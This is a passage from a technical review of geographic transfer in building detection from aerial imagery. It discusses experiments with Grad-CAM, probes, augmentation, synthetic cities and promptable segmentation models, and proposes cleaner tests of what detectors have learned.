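| Berlin 1 | 2.60 | 3.20 | 2.45 |
| Berlin 2 | 2.75 | 3.20 | 2.78 |
| Zurich 1 | 3.02 | 2.80 | 3.16 |
| Zurich 2, including the historic centre | 3.34 | 3.48 | 5.20 |
| Zurich 3 | 4.63 | 4.64 | 5.45 |

In Berlin, the network trained in Zurich was more accurate than the local ones, but it had trained on three areas and each of them on only one. In Zurich, the local and Berlin networks had each trained on two areas, and the Berlin network was less accurate in all three test areas. In two of them, its corrections made the building heights much less accurate. It tended to produce flat roofs and flat ground, which suit the Berlin areas better than the old centre of Zurich, so a rule about shape can be as specific to one city as a rule about colour.

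A problem of scale can also explain part of what looks like a failure to learn shape. Stucker and Schindler subtracted the average height of each tile before giving it to the network. When they instead subtracted the average for the whole training city, the Berlin network's overall error in Zurich 1 rose from 2.80 to 7.27 metres, because the ground in Zurich is hilly. This resembles the case in which a detector learns a general category but calibrates it to the training city.

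Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because the network also used the images. A version that used only heights reduced the building error in Zurich 1 from 3.02 to 2.84 metres, while the version with both images reduced it to 1.91. The researchers tested the heights-only version only within that area. A cleaner test of the shape hypothesis would be to train a building detector on heights alone in one city, then compare it in a second city with a heights-only detector trained there.

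### Attribution maps

An attribution map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the feature maps *A*ₖ of a late layer in the network, each of which records where one learned feature occurs. It calculates how strongly the output would respond to a small increase in each feature, averages this over the image to get a weight *a*ₖ, and displays

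max(0, Σ *a*ₖ*A*ₖ).

Guo and colleagues give the example of an isolated destroyed building. An ordinary classifier labelled it intact, and only 1% of its Grad-CAM map fell on the building. A classifier trained on buildings with swapped surroundings labelled it correctly, with 70% of its map on the building.

The maps are coarse, however. Even the classifier given only the building and its rim had 17% of its map outside the building, where the image showed almost nothing.

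Another method, integrated gradients, can wrongly suggest that a detector ignores shadows. It compares the image with a baseline, often a black image. If *x* is a pixel's value and *b* its baseline value, the pixel's attribution is (*x* − *b*) times the pixel's average effect on the output as the image changes gradually from the baseline to the real one. For a black pixel and a black baseline, *x* − *b* is zero, so the attribution is zero however much the output depends on that pixel. *XRAI* (2019) deals with this by using both a black and a white baseline.

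A map also shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights the edge of a roof, the detector may be using the edge's straightness, its colour or its contrast with the shadow beside it. A researcher can use the map to choose an area to edit, then check whether editing it affects the output more than editing an area of the same size elsewhere.

### Information that is present but may not be used

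A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of an image from a network's internal features. If its predictions are accurate on new images, the features contain information about that property.

In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could predict location from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an image or a place. They used embeddings of 284 European solar farms, chosen because the panels look much alike everywhere. The embeddings came from AlphaEarth, which uses 64 numbers per pixel, and from two versions of a similar system called Tessera. The probes had to predict the positions of farms they hadn't seen, and the researchers kept farms within 25 kilometres of each other in the same cross-validation fold.

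A simple linear probe predicted farm locations with an average error of 180 kilometres from AlphaEarth embeddings and 236 to 257 kilometres from Tessera embeddings. Probes that used the original Sentinel-2 pixel values were off by 381 to 392 kilometres. Random guesses within the range of the training farms were off by 1,350 kilometres, but this is a weak baseline. Because 81% of the farms are in Spain, always guessing the middle of Spain would also do much better. The comparison with the pixel values is more convincing, and it suggests that location is easier to recover from the embeddings than from the raw image.

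None of this shows whether a building detector built on these embeddings would use location, much as the pneumonia detector used the hospital, or ignore it. To find out, a researcher has to change the location information and see whether the detector's output changes. This is Freiesleben's second condition for saying that part of a network represents a concept.

Suppose a probe reads longitude along one direction in the embedding. Let *z* be the embedding and *w* a vector of length 1 in that direction. The researcher replaces *z* with

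*z* − (*w* · *z*)*w*,

which removes everything the embedding contains along *w*, and runs the detector again. If its IoU falls from 0.70 to 0.55, but only to 0.69 after the removal of a random direction instead, the detector was using something along *w*.

If removing the direction that encodes longitude lowers the IoU, the detector may have been using something other than location. For example, if flat roofs are more common in the east, the same direction may also carry information about roofs, and removing it would damage a detector that doesn't use longitude. If the IoU doesn't change, the detector may still be getting the location from other directions. Training a new probe after the removal helps check that the location information is gone, and repeating the test on buildings with similar roofs helps separate the effect of location from that of roof type.

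### When reliance on context is legitimate

A detector that uses a building's surroundings hasn't necessarily learned the wrong thing. Sirko and colleagues' labellers also used paths and shadows to recognise huts. *Dual Local-Global Contextual Pathways for Recognition in Aerial Imagery* (2016) argues that local appearance is often not informative enough in low-resolution aerial images, and that seeing similar houses nearby can make the exact shape of a house easier to make out.

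Sometimes a building's surroundings are part of the definition of its class. The damage scale that Guo and colleagues used counts water around a building as damage, so using floodwater is not a shortcut in that task. When their classifier was given only the building, its score fell by 0.09 on floods and by 0.01 on other disasters.

A reasonable standard for building detection is that context may support the evidence from the building but shouldn't replace it. Suppose two detectors each find 90% of the huts that have paths leading to them. After a researcher removes the paths from the images, the first still finds 80% of the huts and the second only 20%. The first also marks 5% of the wells where paths meet as buildings, and the second marks 60%. These results suggest that the first detector uses paths much as a careful human labeller would, while the second mostly detects places where paths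 end.

How much a model can acceptably rely on a building's surroundings also depends on where people will use the map. In the main dataset that Guo and colleagues studied, excluding floods, only 10% of damaged buildings stood in mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 43%. A model that judged buildings by their neighbours could do well on the main dataset but miss many of the collapsed buildings in İslahiye.

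## What changes in training data and methods reveal

Editing an image can show which features a finished detector uses. A researcher can find out what the detector lacked by changing how it is trained and testing the new version in the same unseen places. If adding images of other cities to the training data raises the score, those images probably supplied something that the source city's images didn't. If recolouring the source city's images raises the score just as much, the buildings there were varied enough, and the old detector had depended too heavily on their colours.

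As with the recoloured training images in earlier tests, a higher score after a change in training shows what a detector could have learned, but not what the original detector had already learned. New training methods also tend to come with more images or cleaner labels, which can raise the score regardless of the method.

### More places

To map where people live, Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Facebook (2017) trained a network to judge whether a small square of a satellite image contained a building. They report in *Building Detection from Satellite Images on a Global Scale* that their first version, trained only on images of Tanzania, was much less accurate in other countries. They then labelled images from more countries and retrained the network on the larger set. The retrained network did better than the first even in Tanzania, although the paper gives no scores for either comparison.

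A network that had learned only local cues would do worse in other countries, as this one did. The improvement in Tanzania is harder to explain that way, because training on foreign buildings shouldn't help a network that relies on features peculiar to Tanzanian ones. The network must have learned something from the other countries that also holds in Tanzania. This could be about buildings, such as how roof edges look in general, or about images, since the team's satellite pictures varied in noise and cloud. The first network may also just have had too few labels, in which case more labels from Tanzania might have worked as well.

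*FOTBCD* (Moubane, 2026) presents a French dataset for finding buildings that have appeared or disappeared between two pictures of the same place taken in different years. It has 27,871 pairs of pictures from 28 French departments, three of which are held out of training. Moubane trained the same network design separately on the French data, on about 20 areas of Texas, and on Christchurch alone, and reported the scores as intersection over union (IoU).

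| Trained on | Tested in France | Tested in Texas | Tested in Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 25 departments | 0.818 | 0.298 | 0.697 |
| Texas | 0.300 | 0.737 | 0.543 |
| Christchurch | 0.342 | 0.730 | 0.894 |

Training on 25 French departments clearly works for three others. Outside France, the French model outperformed the Texan one in Christchurch but scored 0.44 below a local model in Texas. Moubane takes the results as evidence that geographic diversity improves transfer.

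The table has one contrary result, a score of 0.730 in Texas for the model trained on a single city, Christchurch. That is almost the same as the Texan model's score and far above the French model's. The figure may be a misprint, because the paper's text describes large drops when a model trained in either Texas or Christchurch is tested in the other.

If the figure is a misprint, pixel size could explain much of the pattern. The French and Christchurch images are aerial photographs with 20-centimetre pixels, while the Texan ones come from Google Earth and have 50-centimetre pixels. The 25 departments differ in climate, terrain and architecture but not in pixel size, so training on them does little to prepare a network for coarser images. The Texan labels also focus on new construction, whereas the French ones include demolitions. If the figure is correct, neither explanation is enough, since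 Christchurch has the same small pixels as France.

### Diversity or quantity

Datasets that cover more places usually also contain more images. Luo, Ji and Wei (2022), in *A diverse large-scale building dataset*, compared five datasets in which wider coverage did not mean more images. They trained the same network on each dataset and tested it in Kitsap County, Wuxi in China, Dunedin in New Zealand, Potsdam and Khartoum.

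| Training data | Tiles | IoU over the five test places |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 1,359 | 22.4% |
| CrowdAI | 341,058 | 44.2% |
| WHU | 12,430 | 51.3% |
| Inria, without Kitsap County | 14,400 | 52.5% |
| WHU-Mix | 43,727 | 58.9% |

CrowdAI has nearly eight times as many tiles as WHU-Mix and, although its tiles are smaller, about 2.7 times as many pixels in total. Yet the network trained on CrowdAI scored almost 15 points lower. Luo and colleagues think this is because most CrowdAI images come from a single region.

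WHU-Mix's 6.4-point advantage over Inria is less convincing, because the team had also corrected many of the WHU-Mix labels by hand. In a separate test, they trained the network only on West Tyrol and Vienna and tested it against corrected labels for Kitsap County. It scored 59.8% when trained with the original labels and 69.3% when trained with corrected ones. Correcting the labels for the same two places therefore raised the score by 9.5 points, more than WHU-Mix's advantage over Inria.

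That network also scored almost as well in Kitsap County as the network trained on WHU-Mix, which scored 69.8%. WHU-Mix contains the same Austrian images plus images of dozens of other cities, so training on the other cities added almost nothing to the score in Kitsap County.

Compared with training on Inria, training on WHU-Mix raised the score by 16 points in Wuxi and 19 in Dunedin, but lowered it by 14 in Potsdam. More than half of the WHU-Mix tiles show cities and countryside in China, where Wuxi is, and the set also includes the WHU images of Christchurch, which is in New Zealand, like Dunedin. The network trained on WHU alone did slightly better in Dunedin than the one trained on WHU-Mix. Diverse training data may therefore help largely because it is more likely to include somewhere similar to the test city.

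To separate the effect of diverse training data from the effect of more data, a researcher can keep the number of labels fixed and change only how many cities they come from. The images should come from the same camera and season, and one team should label them all.

| Training set | IoU in unseen cities |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tiles from one city | 0.45 |
| 10,000 tiles from one city | 0.48 |
| 100 tiles from each of ten cities | 0.57 |
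| 1,000 tiles from each of ten cities | 0.62 |

Labelling ten times as many tiles adds 0.03 to 0.05, while spreading the same number of tiles over ten cities adds 0.12 to 0.14. The researcher should train the one-city detector separately on each of the ten cities and average the results, in case one city is unusual.

Researchers can also use those ten single-city detectors to check whether training on diverse cities helped only by including one similar to the test city. For each test city, they compare the best of the ten with the detector trained on 100 tiles from each of the ten cities. If the two score about the same, one well-matched training city could account for the result. If the mixed detector scores higher than all ten, despite having only a tenth as many tiles from the best-matched city, it must have combined information from several cities.

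### Changing how the training images look

Augmentation means altering the training images while keeping their labels. It adds no new buildings, so any gain in an unseen city must come from learning something different from the same ones. Luo and colleagues tested a method called batch style mixing, which works as follows:

1. The program takes 16 labelled tiles and randomly flips, rotates and rescales some of them, by a factor of between 0.5 and 2. It makes the same changes to their masks.
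2. It randomly changes the brightness, contrast, colour balance and sharpness of some tiles.
3. It pairs each tile with another from the same batch. An existing network for transferring artistic styles converts both into feature maps, which record how strongly each feature is present at each point.
4. For each feature, it shifts and stretches the tile's values to give them the same mean and standard deviation as the partner's. It averages the result with the original values and converts it back into an image.

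If *f* is a feature value in the tile, μ and σ the feature's mean and standard deviation there, and μ′ and σ′ those in the partner, the shifted value is

σ′(*f* − μ)/σ + μ′.

Suppose *f* is 6, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the partner has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The shifted value is 1 × (6 − 4)/2 + 10 = 11, and averaging it with the original gives 8.5. The tile takes on some of its partner's colour and texture, but its buildings stay where they are, so the mask still matches them.

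All the networks in this table trained on WHU-Mix.

| Changes to the training images | IoU over the five test places | Potsdam | Khartoum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 24.0% | 39.6% |
| Geometry (step 1) | 66.5% | 46.8% | 35.1% |
| Colour (step 2) | 61.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% |
| Style (steps 3 and 4) | 64.7% | 40.6% | 40.4% |
| Geometry and colour | 68.6% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| All three | 72.1% | 58.2% | 48.9% |

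Together, the changes raised the score by 13 points, about twice the difference between Inria and WHU-Mix, without any new labels. A detector can evidently learn much more from a set of buildings than it does through ordinary training.

Flipping, rotating and rescaling helped more than mixing styles, especially in Potsdam. The Potsdam images have 9-centimetre pixels, finer than almost all the training images, so a house there covers many more pixels than a typical house in the training data. Enlarging the training tiles would train the network on buildings closer to that size. German architecture may therefore explain little of the original network's score of 24%. Running that network on Potsdam images resampled to 30-centimetre pixels would be a quick test.

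In Khartoum, changing colours at random lowered the score by 12 points, possibly because it teaches a network to ignore slight differences in tone, which may be all that separates some roofs there from the ground. Adding style mixing to the geometry and colour changes raised the score by almost 20 points, although style mixing alone had hardly helped. Each score seems to come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

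Luo and colleagues also tested five published methods designed to help networks work in unseen conditions. The best, RobustNet, scored 67.5%, about a point less than the network trained with only the geometry and colour changes. The fair comparison for a specialised method is a network already trained with random flips and brightness changes, because a method can clearly outperform a network trained without augmentation and still do no better than these simple changes.

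### Synthetic images of the target city

If a detector fails because the target city's streets and buildings are unfamiliar, artificial pictures of a similar city might help. Song, Tang and Qin (2025), in *Synthetic Data Matters*, generate such pictures from the target city's street network in OpenStreetMap. A program divides the land between the streets into lots, leaves some green, and puts invented buildings on the others. It picks heights, roof types and materials at random from ranges that suit residential or commercial areas. It then renders the scene from above, with the sun in a random position possible for that city. Because the program places every building, the masks are exact.

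The researchers mixed these pictures with real labelled images from another place. They also used adversarial adaptation, in which a second network predicts from the detector's output whether a tile comes from the training set or from real images of the target city. Training adjusts the detector to label the training tiles correctly while making its outputs for the two sets harder to tell apart. This requires images of the target city but no labels for them.

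The table shows IoU in Columbus, Ohio. DSTL is a set of satellite images from several parts of the world.

| Source of real labels | Real images only | With synthetic images, no adversarial step | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| West Tyrol | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| DSTL | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The team repeated the experiment with Chicago as the target. Across the six pairs, the full method improved on using real images only by about 0.16 on average and by 0.29 at most. The two largest gains were for the DSTL detectors, which had barely worked before. The other four pairs gained 0.09 on average.

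The synthetic images made the detector from Austin worse when they were used without the adversarial step. It may have learned cues that identify buildings only in rendered pictures, much as the damage classifier in the previous section learned to find pasted buildings. Adversarial training discourages the use of such cues because they make the training tiles easy to tell from real ones. It isn't dependable, though, since some of the adaptation methods that Xia and colleagues tried on OpenEarthMap lowered the building score.

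A detector trained on real labels from Columbus scored 0.76, far above even the best transferred detector. That score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers cut their images into tiles that overlap by half before setting some aside for validation, which can put the same pixels in both the training and validation sets.

When the team replaced the synthetic Columbus with a synthetic Chicago, the scores in the real Columbus fell by only 0.01 for the Austin detector, 0.05 for the Tyrolean one and 0.04 for the DSTL one. This suggests that most of the gain came from something the two synthetic cities share, such as American building types, materials or lighting, rather than from the layout of Columbus. Variety alone doesn't explain the gain, since two other synthetic datasets, with scenes from around the world, lowered the Tyrolean detector's score from 0.35 to 0.28 with one and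 0.15 with the other.

#### Random roof colours

Song and colleagues also recoloured the surfaces in their synthetic cities by shifting the hue, a colour's position on a 360-degree wheel. Shifting an orange roof from 20 degrees to 220, for example, turns it blue. Brightness and colour intensity stay the same, and grey roofs stay grey because they have no hue to shift. A detector trained on these pictures can't rely on roofs being orange.

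With the recoloured surfaces, IoU in Columbus rose from 0.34 to 0.52 for the detector from Austin, from 0.27 to 0.47 for the one from West Tyrol, and from 0.22 to 0.36 for the one from DSTL. The detectors could have depended on particular colours, but the gain may also have come from the number of tiles, since the recoloured set contained 1,200 and the original only 101. Rendering the same 1,200 scenes with and without the colour shifts would distinguish between these explanations.

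#### Adding information about shape

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-adaptive building extraction method from remote sensing imagery*, give the detector information about shape instead of new pictures. Their program finds likely building corners in the unlabelled target images and takes building edges from the source labels. An extra loss term uses these corners and edges to guide the shapes the detector predicts in both sets of images. The full method also gives the detector building positions from OpenStreetMap. Its IoU was 15% higher than without adaptation and 6% higher than with adaptation but without this added information.

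The positions already contain part of the answer, so those gains are weak evidence of what the detector had learned. Accuracy also improved when the program used only shapes, which is more informative. Ordinary training on the source labels had apparently not made use of some regularities of shape that held in both places.

### Pretrained and promptable models

Song and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so everything the networks learned came from a few thousand tiles. Most recent detectors start with an encoder pretrained on millions of images. If such a detector is trained on one city's labels and works in another, the encoder may have supplied something like the category of buildings. Or the pretraining images may just have included so many kinds of roof, camera and light that little in the new city falls outside them.

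Promptable models allow a more direct test because users can look for buildings without supplying any building labels. Meta's Segment Anything outlines the object a user marks with a box or a point. Mansour, Walther and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Generalizability of Segment Anything Model for Large-Scale Geospatial Segmentation*, tested it on aerial images of Upper Bavaria with 40-centimetre pixels. They combined it with Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a phrase, and with CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption. RemoteCLIP and RemoteSAM are versions of such models trained on overhead images.

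| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Segment Anything, given a box around each real building | 0.84 |
| Segment Anything, given one point on each real building | 0.75 |
| Segment Anything, given boxes that Grounding DINO drew for the word "building" | 0.60 |
| RemoteSAM, given the word "building" | 0.53 |
| Segment Anything outlines everything, CLIP picks out the buildings | 0.49 |
| The same, with eight labelled examples for CLIP | 0.62 |
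| The same, with RemoteCLIP and no examples | 0.67 |

The score of 0.84 shows that Segment Anything is good at finding the edges of objects. It doesn't show that the model recognises buildings, because the boxes it was given already marked the buildings' locations. When a model had to find the buildings from a word, the score fell by about a quarter.

Grounding DINO reached an F1 of 0.60 only after the researchers removed some of its errors. It sometimes drew a box around an entire image, which covers an area about 410 metres wide, and labelled it a building. Before these boxes were removed, F1 was 0.14. Changing the prompt to "building and structure" lowered F1 from 0.60 to 0.49. A model that recognises buildings in general should be less sensitive to wording and shouldn't label a whole neighbourhood as one building. The researchers also left out the images with no buildings, about two thirds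 of the total, which made the test easier because any detection in those images would have been false.

The other results in the table are mixed. RemoteCLIP did much better than CLIP, which suggests that training on overhead images helps. But a smaller version of RemoteCLIP scored only 0.48, and RemoteSAM, which was also trained on overhead images, including many of buildings, did worse than the general-purpose combination with Grounding DINO.

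The method that uses eight examples leaves CLIP's encoder unchanged and compares each new object's features with those of the examples. The improvement from 0.49 to 0.62 therefore suggests that the encoder already represented many buildings differently from their surroundings, and that matching objects to the caption had made poor use of this difference. The method doesn't always help, since it lowered F1 from 0.33 to 0.24 on satellite images of lakes and rivers. None of these scores can be turned into a transfer loss, because the researchers didn't train a detector on the Bavarian images for comparison.

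Some newer models are designed to cover a wide range of scenes. *CrossEarth* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2024) keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and trains the layers around it on labelled images from the source region. During training, it gives patches of these images the colours and textures of scenes from a worldwide collection of more than a million. The researchers reason that training data with a wider range of appearances are more likely to overlap with the images the model is later used on. CrossEarth did best in 26 of 32 tests, which involved new regions, climates, sensors and colour bands. *CrossEarth-SAR* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a similar model for radar images, did best in 20 of 22 tests, including all four that changed only the region.

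These results rank CrossEarth against other models, so they don't show how close it came to a locally trained one. If the worldwide collection includes scenes from the test regions, the appearance of those regions wasn't entirely new to CrossEarth either. The same data leakage affects pretrained encoders in general.

A cleaner experiment would control which regions appear in the encoder's pretraining images. A researcher could pretrain two small encoders on equal numbers of unlabelled images, one set drawn from the whole world and the other from everywhere except Africa. The researcher would then train both to detect buildings, using the same labels from Vienna, and test them in African cities. If the encoder pretrained with African images did much better, its advantage would come from those images. If the two did equally well, and both did much better than a detector trained from scratch,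 pretraining would have supplied features that apply even to kinds of buildings missing from the pretraining images.

### A few labels from the target city

How quickly a detector improves with labels from the target city also says something about what it had learned before. The researcher continues training it on 5, 20, 100 and then more labelled tiles, and after each step measures its score in a separate part of the city. If S(*n*) is the score after *n* tiles, and S* the score of a detector trained on plenty of local labels, the recovery is

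R(*n*) = (S(*n*) − S(0)) / (S* − S(0)).

Plotting R against *n* works best with a logarithmic scale for *n*, because most of the interesting changes happen within the first hundred tiles. A sample of five tiles may happen to show a typical suburb or a single factory, so the researcher should repeat each step with several random selections and average the results.

In this invented example, detectors P and Q have the same design but were trained on different source cities, and S* is 0.75. The last column shows a control that starts from the same pretrained encoder but has never trained on buildings from any other city.

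| Labelled tiles | Detector P | Detector Q | No source city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

P and Q are equally bad at first, so an ordinary transfer test wouldn't distinguish them. With five tiles, P recovers (0.62 − 0.40)/(0.75 − 0.40), or 63% of the loss, and Q recovers 9%. P is unlikely to have learned many new features from so few examples. It probably had useful ones already and only needed to weight them differently or adjust its threshold. Q improves slowly, and after 100 tiles it is hardly better than the control, as one would expect if it had to relearn most of its features.

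The main objection is that five tiles can contain enough examples to teach a network a new local rule. A tile of 512 × 512 pixels, each 30 centimetres wide, covers about 2.4 hectares, so five tiles of a suburb might contain 200 houses. If nearly all of them have dark grey roofs, the network could quickly learn to label dark grey areas as buildings. Its rapid recovery would then come from that rule and would not show what it had learned in the source city.

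The control column tests for this. If the detector without a source city had also reached 0.60 after five tiles, the target city would simply be easy to learn. A control also changes the interpretation of a real result, from Mnih's road detector. A small set of Buffalo labels raised its score there almost to its Massachusetts level, but a network trained only on a small area of Buffalo scored just 0.083 lower. The quick recovery alone therefore doesn't show that the detector had general knowledge about roads, and the 0.083 difference is the clearest evidence that the Massachusetts training helped.

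The control only partly answers the objection, because features can be reusable without being features of buildings in general. Suppose P learned in its source city to detect orange, grey and brown surfaces, and to treat the orange ones as roofs. In a city of grey roofs, it would only have to learn to treat grey surfaces as roofs instead, which could take just a few training tiles. P would then recover faster than the control while still relying on colour. The researcher can check for this by recolouring some of the roofs in the target city's images after the additional training, or by testing P in a district where the roofs are a different colour.

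Ordinary validation scores may not reveal such a rule. Zhang and colleagues trained their global network further on a few countries where it had done poorly, using only labels it had already trained on. Precision and recall rose by 20% to 40% on the validation set, with no sign of overfitting. But when the team looked at maps of whole countries, systematic false detections had become more common in some of them. The validation images came from places that an edge-finding program had picked out as possible buildings, so they probably included little open water or bare ground. The test tiles for a recovery curve should therefore come from all over the target city, including its lakes.
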